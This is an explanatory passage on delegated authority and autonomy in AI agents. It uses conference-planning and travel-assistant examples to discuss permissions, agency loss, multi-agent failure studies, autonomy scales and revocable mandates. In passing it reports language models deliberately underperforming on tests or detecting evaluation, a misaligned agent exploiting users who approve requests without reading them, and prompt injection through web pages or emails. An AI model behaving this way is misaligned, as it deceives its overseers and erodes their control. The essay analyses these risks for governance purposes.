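The alternative is a running total. Ferreira's sets of permissions can change over time, so a payment of £2,000 could be permissible only while at least £2,000 is left. The agents would have to take turns checking the total and spending. If £3,000 is left and two agents check the total at the same moment before each spends £2,000, they will overspend by £1,000.

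Containment also sets only an upper limit, so the coordinator could give the menu agent all of its own permissions without breaking the rule. Tomašev and colleagues say that a delegator should pass on only the permissions the subtask requires. This limits the damage if a stranger uses text on a web page to trick an AI agent into following their instructions. A menu agent that can only search the web would do little harm even if it were tricked.

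### Types of delegated authority

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six types of delegation for AI agents:

| Type | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | acting for the delegator without constraints | The coordinator may do anything that Leila may do |
| Scoped | only some actions or resources | The lunch agent may read dietary needs but not home addresses |
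| Conditional | acting only while a condition holds | The travel agent may book a flight only if the trains are on strike |
| Temporal | acting only during a set period | The coordinator's authority ends the day after the conference |
| Depth-bounded | passing authority on only a set number of times | The coordinator may appoint a lunch agent, which may not appoint anyone |
| Group | acting only if several people approve | Two of the three committee members must approve the room |

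A delegator can combine some of these types, for example by giving the lunch agent one week's access to dietary needs. Full delegation is the simplest to arrange, but containment then allows the agent to do anything Leila could do herself.

Depth-bounded delegation uses a number, *K*, to limit how many levels down a task can be passed. If *K* is 0, the coordinator has to do everything itself. If *K* is 1, it can appoint the lunch agent. The menu agent is one level further down, so it requires a *K* of 2. A low *K* would give Leila's instructions fewer chances to change as agents pass them on, but it would leave the coordinator with more to do.

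In Ibrahim and Li's system, an agent may open a file only if an unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open that file. The agent must also be working in the right context, such as the right project. If Leila's delegation to the coordinator expires, the coordinator and the subagents that depend on that delegation lose their access. Ibrahim and Li only sketch how the system could count the links in a chain or require several approvals.

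### Staying within permissions while pursuing the wrong subgoal

Suppose the coordinator asks the room agent for the cheapest room that seats 80. The agent books a lecture theatre for £1,800. Leila wanted people to talk in groups around tables, but the theatre's seats are bolted to the floor. The room agent acted within its authority and spent well under its limit.

Ferreira's measure of "agency loss" covers cases like this. It is the value of the best act the mandate allows minus the value of what the agent did, both judged by the mandate's standards. If Leila's mandate gives a room with tables a value of 10 and the lecture theatre 4, the loss is 6. Acts outside an agent's authority count separately as violations, even if they turn out well. For example, it would have been a violation if the room agent had spent £5,300 on a perfect room.

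This resembles the residual loss that Jensen and Meckling described, but they measured it by the principal's welfare. If nothing in Leila's mandate favours tables, the lecture theatre might involve no agency loss and still disappoint her.

Tighter permissions would not solve the problem, because they would be as incomplete as Hugh's contract for the orchard. For example, Leila could forbid rooms with fixed seats and still get a room without windows.

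### Whether two agents together can set their own goals

The coordinator chose the lunch agent's goal, and Leila may never have mentioned lunch. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that this gives the two agents together more autonomy than either has alone. They distinguish goal autonomy from "solution autonomy", their term for choosing only the means. For the conference, the argument would be:

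1. Leila gave the coordinator its goal, so the coordinator has only solution autonomy.
2. The coordinator gave the lunch agent its goal, so the lunch agent has only solution autonomy too.
3. The goal of arranging lunch came from within the pair.
4. So the pair has a degree of goal autonomy that neither agent has alone.

The third step is true, but it would be just as true of a single agent. If the coordinator had arranged lunch itself, it would still have come up with a goal that Leila had not mentioned, as Bruno did when he decided to borrow a ladder. Whether or not forming a subgoal counts as goal autonomy, giving the subgoal to a second agent doesn't create any goal autonomy that the coordinator didn't already have.

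One way to test whether a subgoal has become independent is to remove the goal above it. If Leila cancels the conference and all the agents stop, they were pursuing their goals only for her sake. If the lunch agent isn't told about the cancellation and orders 80 meals, the system is pursuing a goal that Leila no longer has. This is a danger in a long chain, but it results from a lost message, and the goal still came from her request.

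Miehling and colleagues make the stronger point that the original request constrains the subgoals less as the chain gets longer. Leila can easily read the coordinator's three subgoals, but if every agent split its task into three, there would be nine at the next level and 27 at the one after. She could not check them all, and if she asked another AI agent to check them, she would have to monitor that agent too.

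Leila's control depends on how specific the instructions are as well as on the length of the chain. An agent at the far end has little room to go wrong if its whole task is to ask one caterer for the price of 80 lunches. She loses more control through a series of broad instructions, each of which leaves the next agent to guess what she wanted.

### How systems of several agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined records of language-model agents working together. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version of the study. In that version, human experts identified 14 kinds of failure across five open-source systems and 150 tasks. The later dataset contains more than 1,600 records from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). A language model labelled the records, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events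 in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its labels agreed closely with those of human experts.

The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares, from an analysis of more than 200 records:

| Category | Share of failures | What it might look like at the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | The lunch agent ignores the instruction to order vegan meals |
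| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | The travel agent knows that a speaker will arrive late but doesn't tell the coordinator |
| Task verification | 21.3% | The coordinator accepts a caterer's price quotation as a confirmed order |

These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often the systems failed. They are also less exact than they look. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes often interact.

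Still, permissions would probably have prevented few of the failures in the table, since an agent can forget the vegan meals while using only the tools it is allowed to use. The lecture theatre failure most closely matches "task derailment", which *LumiMAS* (2025) defines as deviation from the intended goal. A case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more like the ham sandwiches. Several agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

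Cemri and colleagues argued that better language models would not be enough to prevent all these failures, because capable agents can still be badly organized. Clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem by themselves either. The models they studied are now old, and current ones may fail less often or in different ways. But in the strait, the ferry appeared on two maps even though no node had made a mistake, which suggests that some failures would remain.

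The agents in that research shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) extends the comparison to agents that have different principals and keep some information private. It finds that some of the earlier failures also occur here, some get worse, and others change their meaning. For example, if the caterer has its own AI agent, that agent might not mention a cheaper menu. Leila's lunch agent would lack information it needed, but the caterer's agent would be serving its principal well. Other failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records.

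### Limits that a program checks in advance

If a caterer takes Leila's deposit and never turns up, she can sue. She generally can't sue software, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, add that legal obligations alone would not give an AI agent any reason to care about breaking them. They therefore want to prevent breaches instead of punishing them.

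In their system, the parties write the contract in a formal language. Before each use of a tool, for example to book a hotel, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the action will not break the contract. A separate program, the "Airlock", checks the proof and uses the tool only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the agent does most of the computation.

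In the main example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family. The agent may spend no more than €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel does not meet the rating requirement. The agent then books a hotel rated 8 for €900, which leaves €1,100 for the other nights. Later, the agent receives an email telling it to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to detect that the email is a trick.

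This would suit Leila's budget, because the contract can set one total without dividing it into fixed shares. But Ciliberto and colleagues have developed the system for one agent under one contract, and Leila has several agents spending the same money. They also acknowledge that enforcement can't repair a badly written contract. If the contract required only that the room have 80 seats, the Airlock would let the room agent book the lecture theatre.

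### Managing subagents or trusting them

Permissions, progress reports and off switches are ways of managing a subagent from outside. The fewer of these controls a subagent has, the closer it is to "unmanaged agency", in which it pursues its goal however it sees fit.

Some management is useful because a subgoal can stop making sense. Suppose the caterer goes bankrupt and the coordinator decides to hire a food van. The lunch agent should then drop its original order. If its only goal were to complete that order, it might keep trying to save it, or even cancel the van.

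But controls often block useful actions along with harmful ones. If the travel agent may email only the speakers, it can't ask a hotel whether someone can check in after midnight. Leila could instead look for subagents that value honesty and cooperation for their own sake, and give them more freedom. An agent that wanted the conference to go well would drop the old lunch order without anyone forcing it to.

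It is hard to know which agents have these values. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deliberately did badly on tests or recognised that someone was evaluating them. A good record helps, but an agent can build one by accepting only easy tasks. An agent with good values can also choose badly if it lacks information. A menu agent that cared a great deal about Leila might still choose the ham sandwiches if all it knew was that she wanted the cheapest menu for 80 people.

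## A personal AI assistant: degrees of autonomy and the power to revoke

Leila's agents only had to organise one conference, but a personal assistant may work for years. Suppose Nadia restores church organs and spends half the year travelling between churches. She gives an AI assistant access to her calendar, her email and a payment card, and tells it to "take care of my travel".

Researchers would disagree about how autonomous this assistant is. Some would measure how much it does without Nadia, and others would ask only whether somebody can still revoke its authority. Neither approach depends on whether the assistant sets its own goals, which was the test in the house sale.

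### The user's role, from operator to observer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They define agency separately, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. This is close to intentional agency in the house sale example, although they use "intention" loosely enough to cover software.

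A system can have a lot of autonomy and little agency, or the reverse. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. If Nadia's assistant can book trains, hotels and ferries but checks every choice with her, it has more agency than the calculator program and less autonomy.

Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role:

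| Level | Nadia's role | How she gets to a church in Durham |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the trip. The assistant suggests trains, but books one only when she tells it to |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan together and divide the work. She can edit its plan or take over its tasks at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and books the trip, and asks for her preferences along the way. She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
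| 4 | Approver | The assistant makes the choices. It contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant does everything. She can read its log or switch it off |

The assistant moves up to level 2 when it begins to share the planning, and to level 3 when it leads the planning and Nadia only advises. It might then ask what she looks for in a hotel. At level 4 it chooses the hotel itself and asks only whether it may pay. At level 5 it doesn't ask, and her only way to correct it is to switch it off.

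Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the software is. A very capable assistant stays at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for orders, while a much simpler one can run at level 5 if its only job is to check whether trains are late.

They warn that at level 4, a user who has lost interest may approve requests without reading them, and that a badly aligned agent could exploit this to get riskier actions approved. Nadia would then be an observer in practice, though still called an approver. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They suggest exceptions for work so complex that a user would only add mistakes, and for closed environments where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, but booking trains to Durham fits neither exception.

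Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by testing it alone and then increasing the help it gets until it succeeds often enough. Suppose the assistant must complete 90 per cent of a set of test trips to pass. It completes 60 per cent alone, 80 per cent when a user supplies approvals and passwords, and 95 per cent when the user also answers questions about preferences, so it is at level 3.

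This test fits poorly with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. If better software raised the first result from 60 to 92 per cent, the assistant would reach level 5, even if its developer had not changed when it should involve the user. The test does reflect some design decisions, since an assistant that always waits for approval would fail when it worked alone. But a low result could mean either that the developer made the assistant cautious or that the assistant isn't very good at booking trips.

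### Levels A.0 to A.5

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt their scale of autonomy from one that engineers use for self-driving cars. They understand autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control.

| Level | What the system does | Nadia's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | acts only as the principal dictates | fills in a booking form with the details she gives it |
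| A.1: restricted | does one task automatically, with direct oversight of everything else | checks for delays by itself |
| A.2: partial | does a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control | books trains and hotels while she watches |
| A.3: intermediate | does most tasks independently, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | plans the trip, but she decides whether to travel the night before |
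| A.4: high | does everything independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | handles all trips within Britain, but involves her in trips abroad |
| A.5: full | does everything without oversight or control | handles every trip with nobody supervising |

The assistant reaches A.1 when it can do one job by itself, and A.2 when it can do several. At A.3, Nadia no longer has to watch it. It reaches A.4 when it can also make critical decisions in familiar conditions, and A.5 when it can make them in unfamiliar conditions too.

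These levels combine what a system can do with what its principal has to do, and the two don't always match. Suppose the assistant could handle any trip alone, but its developer makes it get Nadia's approval before every payment. Feng and colleagues would put it at level 4 because of that approval. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it could be A.5 based on its ability, or A.3 because it relies on her for critical decisions.

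The two scales also differ at their highest levels. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, Nadia still has a log and an off switch, whereas A.5 means no oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable because the principal loses control. They make an exception only for a system that has limited capabilities, is reliably aligned, and has wholly contained effects.

However high the assistant climbs on either scale, it is still Nadia who wants to get to Durham. Trumpler, de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, make this explicit in a scale for supply chains, in which the human owns the goal at every level. What changes is how much of the work of turning that goal into action passes to the agent:

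- At level 1 the agent mainly carries out tasks. It buys the ticket Nadia has chosen.
- At level 2 it also forms the tasks. It works out that it has to compare fares and reserve a seat.
- At level 3 it splits up the goal. It sees that the trip requires a train, a bed for the night and a van for the organ pipes.
- At levels 4 and 5 it interprets the goal. It decides what "take care of my travel" covers.

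The first three levels appeared in the hedge example, where Bruno had planning autonomy but cut the hedge for Agnes's sake. Interpretation is harder to classify. If the assistant decides that "travel" includes holidays and starts planning a fortnight in Portugal, it could be keeping to Nadia's words while pursuing something she may never have wanted. Her ownership of the goal therefore means less when the assistant decides what the goal is.

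Trumpler and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from authority. Authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. Nadia might give the assistant authority to choose her hotels and find that it still asks her about every one.

### One number or several

An assistant can be at different levels for different tasks. Suppose Nadia is comparing two assistants on Feng and colleagues' scale:

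| Task | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing trains | 5 | 3 |
| Paying | 1 | 3 |
| Finding another route after a cancellation | 5 | 3 |
| Moving appointments | 1 | 3 |

Both assistants average 3, but they would behave very differently. If a train is cancelled while Nadia is inside an organ and can't hear her phone, assistant A will find a new route and then wait for her to pay. The average is also questionable because the levels are only ranks, and nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

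The alternative is to treat autonomy as a vector, a list of values kept separate. Assistant A is (5, 1, 5, 1) and assistant B is (3, 3, 3, 3). One assistant is more autonomous than another only if it scores at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. Neither A nor B does, so they cannot be ranked by overall autonomy. Nadia can still choose between them, but she has to decide which tasks matter most to her.

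Trumpler and colleagues score autonomy separately for each task, based on how much the user delegates, is available for consultation, and collaborates. They tried the score in a simulated supply chain in which companies order beer from one another. Overall, autonomy was only weakly linked to a company's costs, but this overall result hid opposite effects within the chain. Companies further up the chain benefited from more autonomy, while those nearer the customer did worse with it.

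Autonomy levels don't measure how much an assistant can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore describe an AI agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its surroundings, which depends on how much it can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on the physical world. An assistant with £50 to spend on local buses and one with £20,000 to spend on concert tours might both be at A.4, but the second can do much more damage.

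Efficacy is hard to judge for software that spends money. An assistant that only recommends trains acts through Nadia. One that buys the ticket doesn't need her to act on its advice, but it doesn't move any physical object either, so it falls between two of the categories. Goal complexity is easier to judge. Getting to Durham by ten o'clock takes a few steps, whereas a tour of twelve churches with a van full of pipes requires the assistant to balance and order many subgoals, so that goal is at the fourth level above having no goal.

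A designer could divide the assistant up instead of describing it in more detail. In "decomposed agency", separate systems handle goals, planning and action. One program might keep the list of trips that Nadia has approved, a second might plan routes without being able to spend money, and a third might pay only for routes to places on the list. No single program could both come up with a trip to Portugal and buy the tickets.

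The division gives less protection than it seems to if the parts rely on one another. The planner could steer the result by offering only one route, much as Petra could have steered Hugh by showing him only the figures that favoured new trees. The division also slows things down. When a train is cancelled at midnight, a single assistant can rebook at once, but the divided one may have to wait for Nadia to approve a stop that wasn't on the list.

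### A mandate instead of a level

Ferreira, whose rule for containing authority applied to Leila's agents, classifies an AI agent by its relationship to a principal. On his account, an agent is delegated while somebody holds an operative mandate over it, and autonomous when nobody does. The mandate is a record of what the agent may do on the principal's behalf. She must have created it by her own act of authorization, what the agent does for her must originate from it, and she must be able to revoke it. If *J* is the mandate and ∅ means that there is none, then:

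- Delegated agent: J ≠ ∅
- Autonomous agent: J = ∅

By this definition, Nadia's assistant could rise from level 1 to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale and remain delegated, because she can still withdraw its authority. Acting without instructions doesn't make it autonomous either. If it notices a cancelled train at midnight and rebooks, Ferreira calls the action "proactive", but the assistant is still delegated.

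The source of the goals also makes no difference. An autonomous agent may have generated its own goals, received them from its builder or taken them over completely from someone else. Luck and d'Inverno judged autonomy by the source of the goal, so they considered the robot that stopped fitting tyres to recharge autonomous. Ferreira would call the robot delegated if someone at the factory had given it the job and could revoke it.

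Suppose Nadia retires and sets up an assistant to pay for young organ builders' travel. She provides a fund and permanently gives up any right to instruct the assistant, and nobody else gets that right. Ferreira would call it autonomous, although the goal was entirely hers. Luck and d'Inverno would call it a server agent unless it had motivations.

Ferreira's answer is more useful to a young organ builder who wants to complain, because it shows that there is no principal to complain to. But "autonomous" is an odd word for a program that might be unable to pursue any goal except the one Nadia gave it. The goal still came from outside the program, even though nobody can change it now.

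Ferreira is mainly interested in assistants that stay with one person for a long time, which he calls "symbiotic". They need a mandate that lasts from one job to the next, a continuing connection to the principal's situation, and priorities adapted to her. Such an assistant might infer from Nadia's calendar that she is tuning an organ and wait an hour before mentioning a small delay. Ferreira treats waiting as a choice the assistant makes, which a test that counted only completed bookings would miss. The drawback is that the assistant has to observe a great deal of her life. It would also read emails from vicars and organists who never agreed to this, and Nadia can't consent for them.

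### Turning "take care of my travel" into instructions

A mandate has to become something that software can follow. Ferreira divides the result into three parts, and his own example is the request to take care of someone's travel:

| Part | What it settles | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | what the assistant is committed to doing | watch for trips and book them | It ignores trips that Nadia mentions only in emails |
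| Permissions | what it may do | spend up to a limit, and make no booking without confirmation | It applies a limit for one trip to the whole month |
| Priorities | what matters, and how much | punctuality comes before price | It gets her there three hours early every time |

He writes this as J → (I, φ, ρ), where *I* stands for intentions, φ for permissions and ρ for the "profile" that contains the priorities. Korinek and Balwit located the same danger in the step where a principal conveys a goal. Dividing the translation into three parts makes it easier to see what went wrong. If Nadia arrives too early, she should correct the priorities and leave the spending limit unchanged.

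Once the mandate is in place, the assistant has to recognise which messages are instructions. For Ferreira, a message counts as one only if it comes from someone whose authority the system has verified, tells the assistant to act, and calls for action now. If a vicar writes to Nadia, "Book yourself a taxi from the station", the message is evidence that she may need a taxi, not an instruction to the assistant. The same rule protects her from a fraudulent email that demands an urgent payment.

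An instruction from Nadia doesn't automatically widen the assistant's mandate. If the limit is £200 and she tells the assistant to book a flight for £260, it still may not book the flight until she changes the limit. The extra step would irritate her on an ordinary day, since she set the limit and presumably knows what she wants, but she would welcome it if someone had stolen her phone and was asking for the flight.

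The assistant may also learn from experience, but only within the mandate. It can notice that she prefers a window seat and start reserving one. If she has approved three exceptions to the spending limit, it may not conclude that the limit is now £260. Ferreira requires explicit approval for that kind of change.

### Calculating agency loss

As a formula, Ferreira's agency loss, which came up with the lecture theatre, is:

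L = V(best allowed) − V(chosen)

*V* is the value of an action by the mandate's standards, which may differ from the agent's own. Suppose Nadia has to be in Durham at ten on Monday morning, and she has set a limit of £200 for each trip. She wants to arrive on time and rested. The assistant has translated this as "arrive before ten as cheaply as possible". All the numbers here are invented:

| Option | Price | Value by the mandate | Assistant's own score |
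|---|---|---|---|
| Train on Sunday and a hotel | £170 | 9 | 4 |
| Early train on Monday | £90 | 6 | 7 |
| Overnight coach | £35 | 2 | 9 |
| Flight on Sunday and a better hotel | £260 | 10 | not permitted |

The assistant books the coach, so the loss is 9 − 2 = 7. The coach was the best choice by the assistant's own scores, and the assistant would have found nothing wrong with it. If it had booked the early train, the loss would have been 3.

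A loss can also occur when the assistant reads its permissions too narrowly. Suppose the assistant valued the options exactly as Nadia does, but thought "travel" meant only transport, so it was not allowed to book hotels. It would choose the early train, for a loss of 3. The formula counts this loss because the best allowed choice depends on what Nadia permitted, not on what the assistant believed she permitted.

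The evaluator may also use information that the assistant didn't have. If Nadia hurt her back on Friday and told only her doctor, the coach might be worth 0 instead of 2, and the loss would rise to 9. It would be unfair to blame the assistant for the extra 2. Agency loss measures how far the result fell short, and finding out why takes further investigation.

Ferreira traces losses to five sources:

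- *Mandate*: the assistant misunderstood what Nadia wanted.
- *Authority*: her permissions changed as one agent passed work to another.
- *Information*: she couldn't see enough of what it was doing to correct it.
- *Coordination*: two agents each booked her a hotel.
- *Adaptation*: it learned the wrong lesson from earlier trips.

He doesn't add them up, because one loss can have several overlapping causes.

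The flight would have been worth 10, one more than the best option within the limit. If the assistant had booked it, the formula would give a loss of −1, which would make breaking the limit look like a benefit. Ferreira therefore counts violations separately.

He also counts doing too much as a loss. If two options are good enough, the agent should prefer the one that changes less, uses fewer resources and leaves less for the principal to deal with. An assistant that books the train and then rearranges Nadia's week so that she can see Durham Cathedral has done more than she asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi viewed this sort of help more favourably, and Bruno's trip to the tip with the clippings would have pleased most neighbours. Ferreira's rule is safer for an assistant with access to someone's calendar, but it would discourage some favours people would welcome.

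Somebody has to supply the numbers for the calculation, and Nadia may not know how much she dislikes an overnight coach until she has taken one. Ferreira suggests that a test could set reference values in advance, and that in everyday use the principal's corrections could serve instead. Nadia's corrections will be incomplete, because she can only correct what she notices.

### Owning the assistant and holding its mandate

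Nadia holds the mandate, but the assistant probably runs on a company's computers. Ferreira calls the entity an agent belongs to its owner. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, while the principal decides what the agent may do on her behalf.

If Nadia revokes the mandate, the assistant is no longer allowed to book anything for her, but the company can keep the program running. The company can also shut the program down while the mandate is still in force, and the assistant then stops working. One person can hold both powers, for example if Nadia runs the assistant on a computer at home.

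Owning an agent isn't enough to make it delegated. A company could own an agent and be able to switch it off, yet have no authority to direct what it does. Ferreira would call that agent autonomous. If the company also gives the agent goals and keeps the authority to change or revoke them, the company is its principal as well as its owner.

The distinction affects who is responsible for what the assistant does. While Nadia's mandate is in force, the assistant is answerable to her. When nobody holds a mandate, Ferreira holds the agent's owner responsible, and he wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. This leaves some practical questions open. For example, if a software fault makes the assistant reserve forty hotel rooms in Durham, it is unclear who should pay, because the assistant was acting for Nadia but she didn't write the software.

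### A thermostat, a car and a program that plays games

Ferreira's classification has two steps because something can have a mandate without being an agent. To be an agent, a system needs at least a partial form of five things: lasting commitments, perception of its situation, a way to judge what matters, a choice among permitted actions, and the ability to revise its behaviour in response to results. A system that lacks any one of these is a "delegated system" if it has a mandate and an "unmandated system" if it doesn't.

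A thermostat is a delegated system. Setting it to 20 degrees gives it a very small mandate, which the user can change or cancel. But it only compares two temperatures and can't judge whether the difference matters. It is an autonomous agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, but neither autonomous nor an agent under Ferreira's.

The same requirement would exclude a simple version of Nadia's assistant that messages her whenever a train is more than ten minutes late, because following that rule takes no judgment. To meet the requirement, the assistant would have to use stored information, such as her calendar or its memory of earlier trips, to weigh how much the delay matters. Ten minutes might be trivial if she has a free afternoon but serious if she is on her way to play at a funeral. Ferreira classifies a chatbot with no lasting memory as a delegated system. A chatbot that remembers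 earlier conversations and weighs the consequences of using its tools barely qualifies as a delegated agent.

A self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Driving for hours without help doesn't change this, because Ferreira treats that as self-sufficiency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would give the same car a high level of autonomy, and the car fits A.4 if it can do all the driving within one city but needs oversight elsewhere. The two labels are compatible because "delegated" describes who holds authority over the car, while "A.4" describes how much driving it does alone.

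Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. He says it pursues its own goals and answers to no principal. This is the least convincing of the three classifications. Engineers normally decide what counts as winning, and they can change the rules or stop the training. By Ferreira's own test, an owner who gives an agent goals and keeps the authority to override them is its principal.

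He could reply that the engineers own the program and can switch it off, but that it doesn't play on anyone's behalf. That might be true if somebody leaves the program running because they're curious. But if a company trains it in order to sell a chess app, the program seems to be doing a job for the company, much as the riveting robot did for the factory.

### When revocation exists only on paper

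Suppose the assistant's screen has a button marked "Revoke". Nadia presses it, but the company never connected the button to the booking system, so the assistant keeps buying tickets.

Ferreira's definition has awkward consequences here. If revocation is a matter of right, Nadia ended the mandate when she pressed the button. The assistant then became autonomous, although it was only a faulty program that kept doing what it had done the day before. If revocation requires actual power, she could never have revoked the mandate, so by his definition there never was one. The assistant would have been autonomous from its first day, while everybody believed it was working for her.

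He does list design requirements that would prevent this situation. The system should store the mandate separately, record when it expires and who revoked it, and enforce its limits outside the part that learns. But these requirements for building a good assistant don't settle how to classify a bad one. It seems better to record both whether Nadia is entitled to revoke the mandate and whether revoking it has any effect. A similar distinction, from Aghion and Tirole, separates Hugh's right to decide about the orchard from his effective control over it.

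Even if the button works, it may be of little use to Nadia. She sees only the records the assistant produces, and if she doesn't know about a better hotel next to the church, "hotel booked" gives her no reason to intervene. Revoking the mandate may also be too disruptive. After five years the assistant knows her passwords, her allergies and which vicars forget to leave the key, and a replacement would have to learn all of it. She may put up with a lot before she dismisses it, like the seller with only one broker in town.

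An assistant can also ignore a valid mandate. Ferreira treats this as a violation that leaves the agent delegated, not autonomous.

His method of scoring an agent takes violations into account. It starts with a capability score between 0 and 1, which reflects how fully the agent has the features its type requires, and reduces it according to the total severity of its violations:

aligned score = capability × e^(−β × total severity)

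Here *e* is about 2.718, and β sets how strict the scoring is. Suppose Nadia's assistant has a capability score of 0.8. It overspends by £10 (severity 0.1) and emails a bishop without permission (severity 0.4). The total severity is 0.5, so the score falls to about 0.49 if β is 1, or about 0.29 if β is 2. If Nadia has marked a limit as inviolable, such as never giving out her home address, breaching it even once reduces the score to zero.

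The theory doesn't fix β or the severity of each violation, so two scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same values. A low score can show that an assistant often exceeds its limits, whereas the word "delegated" applies equally to an assistant that overspent once and one that overspends every week. Feng and colleagues' levels might also miss the difference, since they describe how much user involvement the developer intended.

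Ferreira wants the power to stop an agent kept out of the agent's reach. Nadia already has one such power, since she can ring her bank and cancel the card if the button doesn't work. The assistant may keep planning trips to Durham, but it can't pay for them with that card.
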